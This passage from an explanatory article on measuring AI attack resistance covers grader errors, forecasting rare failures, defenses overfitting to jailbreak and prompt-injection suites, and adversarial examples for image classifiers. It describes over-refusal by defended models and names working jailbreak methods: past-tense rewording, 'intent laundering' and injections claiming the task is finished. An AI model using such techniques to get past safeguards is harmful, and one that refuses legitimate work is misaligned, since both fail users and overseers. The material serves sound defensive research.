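|---|---|---|
| Perfect grader | 1.00 | 4.1% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.97 | 4.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.65 | 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.17 | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.06 | 68% |

If the worst of these graders found no successes, attacks could still be succeeding two-thirds of the time. Repeated runs would help if the grader's mistakes were independent. In ten successful runs of the same scenario, a grader with a recall of 0.06 would detect at least one success 46% of the time, and the upper bound on the success rate would fall to about 9%. But answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, so a grader that misses one success will probably miss most of the others.

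Graders can fail for superficial reasons. When Gao added a one-sentence refusal before answers that the three language models had correctly judged harmful, the models changed their verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases. The trained classifier did so in 0.4%. A model that apologizes and then gives the harmful help anyway could therefore be counted as having resisted the attack. Gao used small models and didn't tune their instructions, so larger or better-instructed graders may do much better.

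*The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) found a similar problem with graders that sort answers into several categories. Eight graders reported success rates ranging from 1.0% to 24.8% on the same answers. Some of the smaller graders labeled answers that gave harmful help as evasive. The paper suggests counting how often a grader uses each label, because one that almost never uses the label for compliance may be unable to recognize it.

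The recall figures come from jailbreak tests. Prompt injections are easier to score, but a scoring program can still miss a successful attack, for example if it checks only for a message to one address and the agent leaks the data by another route.

An attack planted on a web page can fail simply because the agent never reads the page. In *The limits of Claude's web access*, Saxton (2026) ran small informal tests of Claude Code in September 2026 and found that most of the time it hadn't read the page he sent it to. Sometimes Anthropic's blocklist stopped the request, and sometimes the site refused automated visitors. A test suite that planted its attacks on such pages could record successful defenses without testing the model.

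Testers can guard against this by logging which attacks reached the model and counting only those. If only 40 of 72 attacks had reached it, the upper bound would rise from 4.1% to 7.2%. A test of the whole product might reasonably count a blocked page, because the block protects the user on that occasion. But an attacker can move the same text to a page or an email that the agent can read.

**The model is too weak to carry out the attack.** Some attacks take several steps, such as finding a file, logging in to a service and uploading the file there. A weak agent may accept the injected instruction and then fail halfway. Suppose an agent can complete such a task only 10% of the time when its own user asks. Even if it obeyed every injection, the attack success rate would be only about 10%, and in a short test it could easily be zero. The low rate would be accurate for the current agent, but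 it would rise if the developer installed a more capable model that was just as obedient. Testers can check for this by having the user openly request the same actions in a safe copy of the environment. If the agent can't perform them there either, a zero success rate is not evidence that it resists injections.

A system that refuses everything gets a perfect score on injection tests, just as it does on refusal tests, so a report of zero successful attacks should include the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, both with and without attacks present. Anthropic says that teams using auto mode produce about 25% more code changes, so auto mode evidently isn't refusing everything. Excessive blocking can also do direct harm. Willison notes that in a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude detected the intrusion and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

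The Trajectory Labs test holds up fairly well against these objections, mainly because the testers ran the same scenarios on another company's agent, Sol. With Sol's permissions fully open, 19.03% of attempts through the same browser connection succeeded, so the attacks must have been readable and possible to carry out, and the grader must have recognized at least some successes. This comparison serves as a positive control, like the sample known to be infected that a medical laboratory runs to check that its test can detect a disease. The zero result for those 72 scenarios is therefore probably real.

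### Forecasting failures too rare for a small test

A system that passes a small test may still fail regularly in use. Developers test models on hundreds or thousands of queries, while widely used models answer billions a day. The upper bound is of limited help at this scale because it counts every failed attack the same, whether the attack had one chance in 100 of succeeding or one in a billion.

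Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use that difference in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each query in a test, they estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behavior. A language model produces text in small pieces and assigns a probability to each possible next piece, so they can calculate the probability of a particular harmful sentence without seeing the model produce it. When many different answers would be harmful, they sample 100 or more answers to the same query and count the harmful ones.

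The next step is to estimate how bad the worst query would be in a much larger set. The researchers convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They take the ten highest scores and compare each with the share S of test queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, predicts that under fairly general conditions these points will lie close to a straight line:

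ln S = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten points and extend the line to much smaller shares. For a deployment of n queries, they read the score off the line at S = 1/n and convert it back into a probability, which is their forecast for the most dangerous query among the n.

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one in 1,000,000 (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The factor is then 4/6, or two-thirds. The line predicts a chance of about one in 460 for the worst query in 10,000, one in 60 for the worst in 100,000, and one in 15 for the worst in a million. A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have recorded no harmful answers.

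The total risk can be large even if no single query is dangerous, because many tiny probabilities can add up to near certainty.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They compared forecasts made from 100 to 1,000 queries with the results of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. Some forecasts missed by much more, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

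In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases. A developer could use a forecast like this as a warning that a clean test result won't last, but it isn't precise enough to certify that a model is safe.

The method assumes that the straight line continues well beyond the data, although only ten points determine it and a different sample of test queries could tilt it. The largest deployments in the experiments were less than a thousand times the size of the tests, so forecasts for billions of queries remain an extrapolation. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in deployment. For misuse, this means assuming that attackers don't adapt to the model, and the researchers acknowledge that real attackers may.

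The Trajectory Labs data couldn't support such a forecast. Ten failures in ten runs show only that a scenario's success probability is probably below 26%, so the data couldn't distinguish among the 72 scenarios. With better estimates for each scenario, the method could forecast the success probability of the worst of 100,000 similar scenarios, but not that of an attack someone built specifically for auto mode.

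The alternative is to search for failures directly by optimizing the attack against the model. Jones and colleagues point out that this method also has errors. A search may find failures too rare to occur in ordinary use, and it may miss serious ones if it covers the wrong kind of input or stops too early. Finding overly rare failures matters less for security, because an attacker can repeat a rare failure on purpose once someone has found it.

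## Why do defenses come to fit the attacks they are tested on?

A fixed suite fairly measures how a defense handles similar attacks only if the suite did not influence how the defense was built, but it often does. Developers may train a model on the suite's attacks or close copies of them. They may also adjust prompts, filters and thresholds until none of the attacks succeed, or build many defenses and keep the one that scores best. Published attacks can also end up in the training data of later models unintentionally.

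A defense can lower the success rate on a test suite without making the system much safer. A defense against jailbreaks should react to the harmful aim of a request, and a defense against prompt injection should react to instructions from a source that has no right to give any. But known attacks also share wording, templates and formats, and a defense that overfits by reacting only to those can score just as well. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* that when a surface feature of the training examples predicts the label "attack" much better than the intent does, a model can minimize its training errors by relying on that feature.

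### Training on the suite or near copies of it

To train a model against attacks, a developer pairs each attack with the response the model should give, then adjusts the model until it gives that response. If the attacks come from the test suite, the model may memorize them. Training on close copies of the suite's attacks has a similar effect, and such copies are common because developers often generate training attacks from the same few templates that appear in the suites.

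Li and colleagues looked for the shortcuts that such training produces in Llama 3 and Mistral models. They tested two defenses, StruQ and SecAlign, whose training attacks tend to come late in the prompt. When a prompt contained two harmless general-knowledge exam questions, Llama 3 with StruQ refused the first 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time, while the undefended model refused the second 4% of the time. The defended model had apparently learned to treat whatever came last as a likely attack. Adding a single word common in attacks also raised refusals of harmless prompts by up to 50%, but adding neutral technical words of similar length did not.

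False refusals show which cues a defense uses, but they don't prove that it misses attacks without those cues. Golchin and Wetter (2026) tested this more directly in *Intent Laundering*. They had a language model rewrite the prompts of AdvBench, a popular jailbreak suite, to remove openly alarming language but keep the malicious aim. On AdvBench, the mean attack success rate across ten models was 3.86% with the original prompts and 87.54% with the rewritten ones. The same rewriting raised the HarmBench rate from 10.55% to 79.10%. The grader counted only answers that were both unsafe and practical, but the rewriting sometimes moved a request from the real world to an invented setting, so some answers may have been less useful to a criminal than these rates suggest. Even so, the increase is so large that wording must explain much of the original refusal rate.

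Golchin and Wetter also found that over 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were nearly identical to another prompt in the suite. If a developer trains on a random half of such a suite and tests on the other half, many of the test prompts will be near copies of training prompts.

### The PIPETTE study

Training on more attacks doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Each trains a language model to write prompt injections by rewarding it when an injection works. The researchers ran both tools against two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, in 560 scenarios and kept every injection that worked.

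PISmith looked much stronger than RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B. It broke 68.75% of the scenarios at least once and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. The tools were closer on Llama, with 1,783 and 1,671 injections.

The researchers then trained two models to resist one collection or the other. They used two methods with each model, which made four setups. In supervised training, the model learns to repeat the actions it took when there was no injection. In reinforcement learning, it acts on its own and earns a reward if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

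The researchers then tested each trained model against three attacks it had not been trained on. One was a fixed attack that imitates chat formatting, and the other two were adaptive searches that could make about 250 attempts per scenario. The table shows how many of 40 scenarios the most successful of the three attacks broke. The last column is for a third collection, from the researchers' own attack tool.

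| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defense in three of the four setups. Only the first difference, 19 to 11, is large, and the others are one or two scenarios. Even the large difference would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally robust and their results independent. The study is evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a stronger defense, but it is weaker evidence that a larger collection makes the defense worse.

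He and colleagues think that both tools kept repeating themselves. Once a tool finds a technique that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn more rewards by using that technique in every scenario. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in text. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool could satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on the results is therefore trained on thousands of rewordings of a few techniques. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), a news report on the study, describes the extra attacks as copies that do not add coverage.

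To check this, the researchers had a language model describe how each injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They converted the descriptions into vectors and looked for a small set of basic techniques, 32 in their setup, that could be combined to approximate all of them. Each description x becomes a weighted sum

x ≈ γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + … + γ₃₂d₃₂

where the d's are the basic techniques and most of the weights γ are zero. A second language model then judges how fully the best-matching techniques explain a new attack, on a scale that the researchers convert to run from 0 to 1.

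If a tool keeps finding new techniques, its growing collection should explain unfamiliar attacks increasingly well. But RL-Hammer's score on the chat-imitating attacks leveled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's score stagnated or drifted downward early in training.

**A reward for new techniques.** PIPETTE's attack tool gets the usual reward for a successful injection plus a bonus for using an unfamiliar technique:

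bonus = success × (1 − explained)

Success is 1 or 0, and "explained" is the score just described. A working injection that known techniques explain completely gets no bonus, while one with an explanation score of 0.25 gets a bonus of 0.75. A failed injection gets nothing, so the tool can't get the bonus by writing gibberish. The researchers update the list of techniques every 25 training steps and keep the old entries, so the tool can't regain the bonus by returning to an old technique. With this bonus, the explanation score on the unfamiliar attacks reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama.

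*AutoPI* (2026), which describes another attack tool from the same month, also reports variety of technique as a separate goal. Most earlier injection tools were designed only to achieve a high success rate with few queries.

PIPETTE also changes how the defended model learns. Before each action, the model must check whether the material it just read contains an instruction and whether the planned action serves the user's request. These checks concern the source and purpose of an instruction, which are closer to what a defense should learn than the wording of known attacks.

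The next table compares the complete PIPETTE method with other trained defenses on the same models. The fixed column shows the average over five attacks from outside the training data, each run on 420 AgentDojo scenarios. The adaptive column shows the share of the 40 scenarios that the stronger of the two searches broke.

| Model | Defense | Fixed attacks | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 0.81% | 12.5% |
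| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0.43% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 0.52% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 0.48% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in training only | 47.29% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 2.24% | 10.0% |

On Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD and PIPETTE performed almost equally against the fixed attacks, but the adaptive search broke 12 of 40 scenarios against SecOPD and only two against PIPETTE. Qwen3-4B completed 61.86% of ordinary tasks before PIPETTE training and 64.95% after it, so PIPETTE didn't get its low attack success rates by making the agents refuse everything.

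With only 40 scenarios, each counts for 2.5 percentage points, so small differences mean little. The researchers also chose scenarios in which fixed attacks had already beaten the undefended Qwen3-4B. This makes the test demanding, but its results don't estimate the success rate over all AgentDojo scenarios, and the difference between the two columns doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation. The searches used a small attacker model with four billion parameters, and a stronger attacker might succeed in more scenarios.

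The explanation is also less certain than the results. A language model scores the techniques, and nobody has checked its scores against human judgments. PIPETTE's collection, with 8,299 injections on Qwen3-4B, was both the largest and the most varied of the three, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. As He and colleagues acknowledge, they haven't shown that narrow coverage is the only cause of the weaker defenses.

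### Tuning until the suite is quiet

A developer can overfit a defense without training any model. Suppose a filter gives each incoming email a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.8. Five of a suite's 200 attacks get through, with scores between 0.62 and 0.78. The developer lowers the threshold to 0.6, and none of the attacks get through. The filter is no better at recognizing attacks than before. Its threshold is now just low enough to block the lowest-scoring attack in this suite, but an attack in a different format might score 0.2. Lowering the threshold that far would probably block a lot of ordinary email.

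Standing instructions can overfit in the same way. The developer reads the attacks that succeeded, adds a sentence warning the model about similar text, and runs the suite again. After twenty rounds, the instructions may amount to a description of the suite's templates.

Tests by He and colleagues show how uneven a filter's coverage can be. With a filter called PromptGuard in front of Qwen3-4B, two of the five fixed attacks never succeeded. Two others succeeded 20.00% and 31.19% of the time, compared with 27.38% and 41.90% without a defense. A developer who had tuned the filter on only the two attacks that never succeeded would have seen a perfect score and stopped. The researchers used the filter as they found it, so their results show that its coverage was uneven but not how it became so. The filter also discards the whole email or document when it detects an attack. Under the two attacks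 that never succeeded, the agent finished fewer than 20% of its users' tasks, compared with about 46% when it had no defense.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

Selection can produce overfitting even if nobody looks at a single attack. Suppose a team builds 50 defenses, each of which lets through 5% of all attacks of a certain kind, and tests them on a suite of 100 such attacks. The chance that a particular defense lets through at most one attack is

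0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 3.7%

If the 50 results are independent, the chance that at least one defense has a measured attack success rate of 1% or lower is 1 − (1 − 0.037)⁵⁰, or about 85%, so the team would probably publish a rate of 0% or 1% for a defense whose true rate is 5%. Real candidates usually share a base model and tend to fail on the same attacks, which would shrink the effect but not eliminate it.

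A larger suite reduces this kind of luck, but selection still favors defenses that happen to suit the suite's templates. If most of the attacks begin with the same phrase, a defense that reacts to that phrase will win whether the suite has 100 attacks or 100,000.

Selection also happens across a whole field, because researchers are more likely to publish defenses that score well. Golchin and Wetter count more than 5,700 papers that cite AdvBench, HarmBench or their main derivatives.

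### Published attacks in training data

Researchers usually publish their attacks so that others can check and build on the results. Developers then train new models on text from the web, which can include these attacks, and may also add known attacks to their safety training on purpose. A later model may therefore recognize the exact strings or well-known templates in a suite. Developers can prevent some of this by excluding a suite from training, as OpenAI did with the 2025 contest attacks before testing GPT-5.6.

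The evidence for this kind of overfitting is mostly indirect, because outsiders rarely know what is in a model's training data. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tested public attack strings that an optimizer had found using a different model, Vicuna. The strings succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o on these or similar strings, but the drop may also have occurred because strings tuned to one model don't always work on another.

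Andriushchenko and Flammarion's main finding was that GPT-4o remained vulnerable to a much simpler attack. They had a language model rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. Direct requests succeeded 1% of the time, while a single past-tense version succeeded 57% of the time. When they tried 20 past-tense versions of each request, at least one succeeded for 88% of the requests (65% under a stricter grader). The same number of future-tense attempts succeeded for 61%, so rewording accounted for much of the effect, but the past tense added to it. The models had probably learned to refuse requests in the form most common in their refusal training, without fully learning to recognize the same aim in another form.

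Training could fix this weakness. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 requests and tested it on 50 other requests. When refusals made up 5% of the training examples, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to zero, but the model also refused 22% of borderline harmless requests, up from 3%. The training worked on new subjects in the same tense, but this doesn't show that it would work on another kind of rewording.

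Later models have improved unevenly. The past-tense attack still worked on 78% of requests to o1-preview, an early reasoning model, though the answers were often less detailed. In the summer of 2025, about a year after the finding appeared, OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in a joint exercise with Anthropic. The two models resisted most jailbreaks but were most vulnerable to this one. OpenAI's o3 resisted it better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse than either company's reasoning models. Several older, better-known attacks had largely stopped working, so a suite made only of those would have missed the weakness.

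Past-tense framing still has some effect on image generators. *PAST2HARM* (2026) reports a 26% success rate within two attempts on GPT-Image-2. The strongest text models have become much harder to jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack in its tests. That result covers jailbreaks as a whole and doesn't isolate past-tense framing.

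### The comparison with ImageNet

Image recognition gives one reason to doubt that overfitting matters much. For years, researchers compared models on the same test sets, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) and ImageNet (a much wider range of photographs). Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) worried in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* that this reuse had made the scores unreliable. They later built new test sets for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

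As Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, report, accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet. They split the change in a model's error rate into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L_S is the error rate on the old test set and L_S′ the rate on the new one. D and D′ are the populations of images that the two sets represent. The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the effect of tuning models to the particular images in the old set. The second is the distribution gap, which arises if the new population is harder. The third comes from chance in sampling the new set.

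Recent models generally lost less accuracy on the new images than older models did. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older one fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. If tuning to the old images had caused the drop, recent models should have lost the most, since they came after more years of tuning. The ranking of the models also hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that years of reusing the old ones had done little damage.

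This is evidence against assuming that every reused test is worthless. It is most relevant to tuning and selection, because researchers didn't normally train on the test images. It also suggests that a new attack suite written in the same way as the old one might rank defenses in much the same order. The models that were stronger on ART were also stronger in the later contest with new scenarios.

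But nobody chose the new photographs to fool a particular model. Recht and colleagues call their setting "benign" and tried to keep D′ close to D. An attacker looks for the D′ on which a defense fails most often, and can choose a different one for each defense. The distribution gap can then be very large even if the adaptivity gap is zero, and two defenses that tie on the old suite can perform very differently on new attacks, as SecOPD and PIPETTE did. Rankings can also change with the kind of attack. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, Conley and Chang (2026) found that leading models ranked differently under attacks spread over several messages than under single-message attacks.

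A modest drop also matters more in security, where attackers can reuse any attack that works. An image classifier that falls from 83% to 72% accuracy is still useful for sorting photographs, but a payment agent that lets through 11% of new attacks is a serious risk.

### Holding out attack families

Developers can measure this overfitting by withholding all attacks that use certain techniques. Withholding attacks at random is much less informative, because rewordings of the same attack will end up in both the withheld set and the remaining set.

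*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how much a detector's score can depend on how the data is split between training and testing. Fomin trained simple detectors on the internal activity of language models, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. With a random split, a detector based on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996, meaning a 99.6% chance of rating a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless prompt. When Fomin withheld one entire dataset at a time and tested on that, the AUC fell to 0.912.

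The detectors had partly learned to recognize which dataset a prompt came from. Many of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so recognizing the dataset was often enough to classify the prompt correctly. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Fomin withheld datasets rather than attack techniques, but the same procedure works for withholding attack families.

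The developer first groups the attacks by technique and sets one group aside. The developer must not use that group in any step that shapes the defense, including training, writing prompts, setting thresholds and choosing among candidates. The developer then tests the finished defense on that group, and repeats the whole process for each of the other groups.

Some attack families are harder to defend against than others, which can distort a comparison between families used in training and families withheld from it. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), attacks that disguise a request with fixed obfuscation succeeded 0.17% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8, while persuasion succeeded 3.00% of the time. If a developer had trained on obfuscation and withheld persuasion, the higher rate for persuasion could look like overfitting even if there were none. A better test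 compares each family's success rate against a defense trained on other examples of that family with its rate against a defense trained on none.

In an invented example, a developer has five families of prompt injections with 200 attacks each. The "seen" column below covers new attacks from families the defense was trained on.

| Attack family | No defense | Family seen | Family held out |
|---|---|---|---|
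| Plain override | 40% | 1% | 6% |
| Claim that the task is finished | 50% | 2% | 30% |
| Forged formatting | 60% | 2% | 48% |
| Appeal to authority | 30% | 3% | 9% |
| Fake error message | 45% | 2% | 27% |
| Average | 45% | 2% | 24% |

A random split would give an attack success rate of about 2%, because every attack family would appear in training. The defense lets through an average of 24% of attacks from families it hasn't seen. It lowers the success rate by 43 percentage points for seen families and 21 for unseen ones, so about half of the protection carries over to new families.

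The individual rows show where the defense needs work, so the worst row deserves as much attention as the average. When plain overrides are left out, their success rate rises only to 6%, so most of the protection against them is not specific to that family. Forged formatting, the worst row, succeeds 48% of the time when the defense hasn't seen it, not far below the 60% without any defense.

The result depends on how the developer groups attacks into families. If two families share a technique, training on one will prepare the defense for the other and the gap will look too small. The developer also has to avoid adjusting the defense after seeing the held-out results, because doing so makes the held-out family part of the tuning. And if the base model's original training data included a published technique, leaving that family out of the defense's training doesn't make it unseen. To test on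 unseen techniques, the developer needs ones that appeared only after the model's training data was collected.

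## What did earlier research on image classifiers find?

Developers can generate attacks that a defense has never seen, and researchers worked out how to do this for image classifiers before language models became widespread. An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to a category such as "truck" or "frog". In three studies between 2017 and 2020, researchers re-tested about thirty published defenses for these classifiers and found that most protected far less than their developers had reported.

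### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed within a small limit so that a classifier mislabels it. On CIFAR-10, each color value can usually change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A person would still recognize a truck in an image changed this much.

To find such an image, the attacker needs a loss, a number that grows as the classifier gets closer to a mistake. The gradient of the loss shows, for every color value in the image, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats one step:

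x ← Proj(x + α · sign(∇L))

Here x is the current image, ∇L is the gradient and α is a small step size. The attack moves every value slightly in the harmful direction, and Proj then pulls back any value that has gone past the limit.

Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 color values. Suppose a classifier chose between two categories using a weighted sum of these values, each scaled from 0 to 1, and every weight was either 0.01 or −0.01. Random changes of 8/255 to each value would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the sum by about 0.02. An attacker who raised the values with positive weights and lowered the others by the same amount would shift it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Testing with random noise would therefore be a poor way to measure the worst case.

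Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network that read handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. After a single gradient step its accuracy was 6.4%. (The limit was 30% of the brightness range, which is standard for these simple black-and-white images.)

Researchers report a defense's robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under attack. The measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since a better attack might fool the classifier on more images.

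### Ten detectors

Many early defenses tried to detect adversarial examples and reject them. Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten of the detection methods they tested in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017).

One method retrained a digit classifier with an extra category for adversarial images, using attacks computed in advance against the original classifier as training examples. The new version caught 98.5% of fresh attacks on the original. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack algorithm directly on the new version, and it succeeded every time. The changes to the images were only about 10% larger on average than those that fooled the original. The attacker didn't need access to the new version either. When Carlini and Wagner attacked a copy trained on different data, 98% of the resulting images also fooled the new version.

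Another detector relied on faint marks that typical attacks left in the blank borders of the digit images. These marks have nothing to do with why an adversarial example works, and an attacker could avoid making them. The method detected nothing on color photographs, which have no blank borders.

The most resistant method ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and rejected images on which the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the images in Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They worked out that their loss function was hard to optimize, wrote a new one, and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have greatly overestimated the defense's robustness. The defense did force attacks to change CIFAR-10 images about five times as much, but the changes were still too small to see.

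### Masked gradients

A gradient attack fails if the gradient is useless, even when an adversarial image exists. Researchers call this gradient masking. It is like replacing a smooth hillside with a staircase of the same height. Someone who can feel only the ground underfoot finds each step flat and can't tell which way is up.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a single machine learning conference, all claimed to be robust against attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

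Thermometer encoding converts each color value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The row changes in steps, so a small change in color usually leaves it the same, and the gradient is zero. The defense's developers had combined it with training on adversarial examples and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues used the real defense to get predictions but replaced the steps with a smooth ramp when calculating gradients. Robust accuracy fell to 30%, lower than the same kind of training achieved without the encoding.

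Other defenses masked gradients with randomness, for example by resizing each image at random before classifying it. A gradient calculated for one random size may be wrong for the next. The paper that proposed this defense had dismissed an attack over many sizes as computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. A third group of defenses passed the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient became too small or too large to use.

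Testers can look for signs of masking. An attacker with full access can do everything an attacker without it can, so if transferred attacks work better than direct ones, the direct attack must be failing for technical reasons. Thermometer encoding showed this sign before anyone broke it. Images made against another model had cut its accuracy to 67%, while direct attacks had cut it only to 80%. It is also suspicious if one gradient step works better than many, if random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, or if allowing larger changes to the image doesn't help the attacker. With no limit on changes, an attack should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the whole picture.

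### Thirteen defenses that had already faced adaptive attacks

In response to the criticism, researchers began testing more new defenses against adaptive attacks. The share tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues then chose thirteen recent defenses and circumvented all of them.

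The k-Winners-Take-All defense keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which signals it keeps, so the output changes abruptly and each gradient is accurate only for images very close to the one where it was computed. The developers had reported 50.0% robust accuracy for their best version. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it using gradients averaged over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of each image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

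They found that developers could have tested the defenses properly with existing tools. Developers had often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defense without considering what the new defense changed. Several original tests had also optimized a loss that corresponded poorly to a successful attack, so even a perfect optimizer could have failed. The new attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. One complicated, partly random classifier misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could simply resubmit the same picture until it made a mistake.

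No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and always need tuning to the particular defense. A reader therefore can't rely on the label "adaptive" alone and has to judge how hard the testers tried.

### Stored attacks and fresh ones in training

How well training on adversarial examples protects a model depends heavily on where the examples come from. A stored example exploits weaknesses the model had when the example was computed. Each training step changes the model's parameters, and so changes which small alterations to an image cause the most error. The trained model can therefore classify all the stored images correctly and still be fooled by new ones computed from its current gradients, as happened to the detector with the extra category.

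One of the nine defenses that Athalye and colleagues examined added adversarial examples computed against an earlier model to the training data, and supplemented them with one-step attacks, which take little compute. Its robust accuracy was 16% at a perturbation limit about half the usual size. A model trained only on strong, freshly generated attacks scored over 70% at the same limit. The two methods differed in more than the age of their examples, so age alone can't account for the gap.

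Fresh examples don't help if the attack that makes them is weak. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on large one-step attacks overfit to a narrow set of images and had no robustness against PGD. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) explains that a network can lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by changing its gradients so that the one-step attack produces harmless images. Even undefended models could easily classify some of the images from such attacks. Training against a weak attack can therefore mask a network's gradients unintentionally.

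Mądry and colleagues instead trained against the strongest attack they could run. Their method, adversarial training, looks for parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where x is an image, y its correct category and δ any change within the limit. The inner part is the attack and the outer part is the training. For each batch of CIFAR-10 images, they ran seven steps of PGD against the network as it stood at that moment, trained it on the results, and moved to the next batch. The network never faced a fixed set of attacks that it could memorize.

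The table shows how the resulting network did on CIFAR-10.

| Images shown to the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.3% |
| PGD attacks made against an ordinary, undefended network | 86.0% |
| PGD attacks made against a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| Direct attack, 1 step | 56.1% |
| Direct attack, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| Direct attack, 20 steps | 45.8% |

A tester who collected images that fooled the undefended network and replayed them on the defended one would have measured 86.0% accuracy and concluded that attacks had little effect. The direct attack shows that the defended network's robust accuracy is at most 45.8%.

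This robustness was real, since Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce it further in their own tests, but it was limited. Attacks still succeeded more than half the time. The network was also less accurate on unaltered images than the same architecture with normal training, which reached 95.2%. On handwritten digits, accuracy dropped sharply once the attacker could exceed the limit used in training.

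*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarial training is still one of the two strongest approaches for images, though some versions now use 300 million different training images. The paper cites an analysis concluding that more computing power alone is unlikely to make adversarially trained classifiers as robust as humans. Adversarial training reduces accuracy on ordinary images less than it once did, but still substantially, according to *VanillaBench* (2026).

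### AutoAttack and RobustBench

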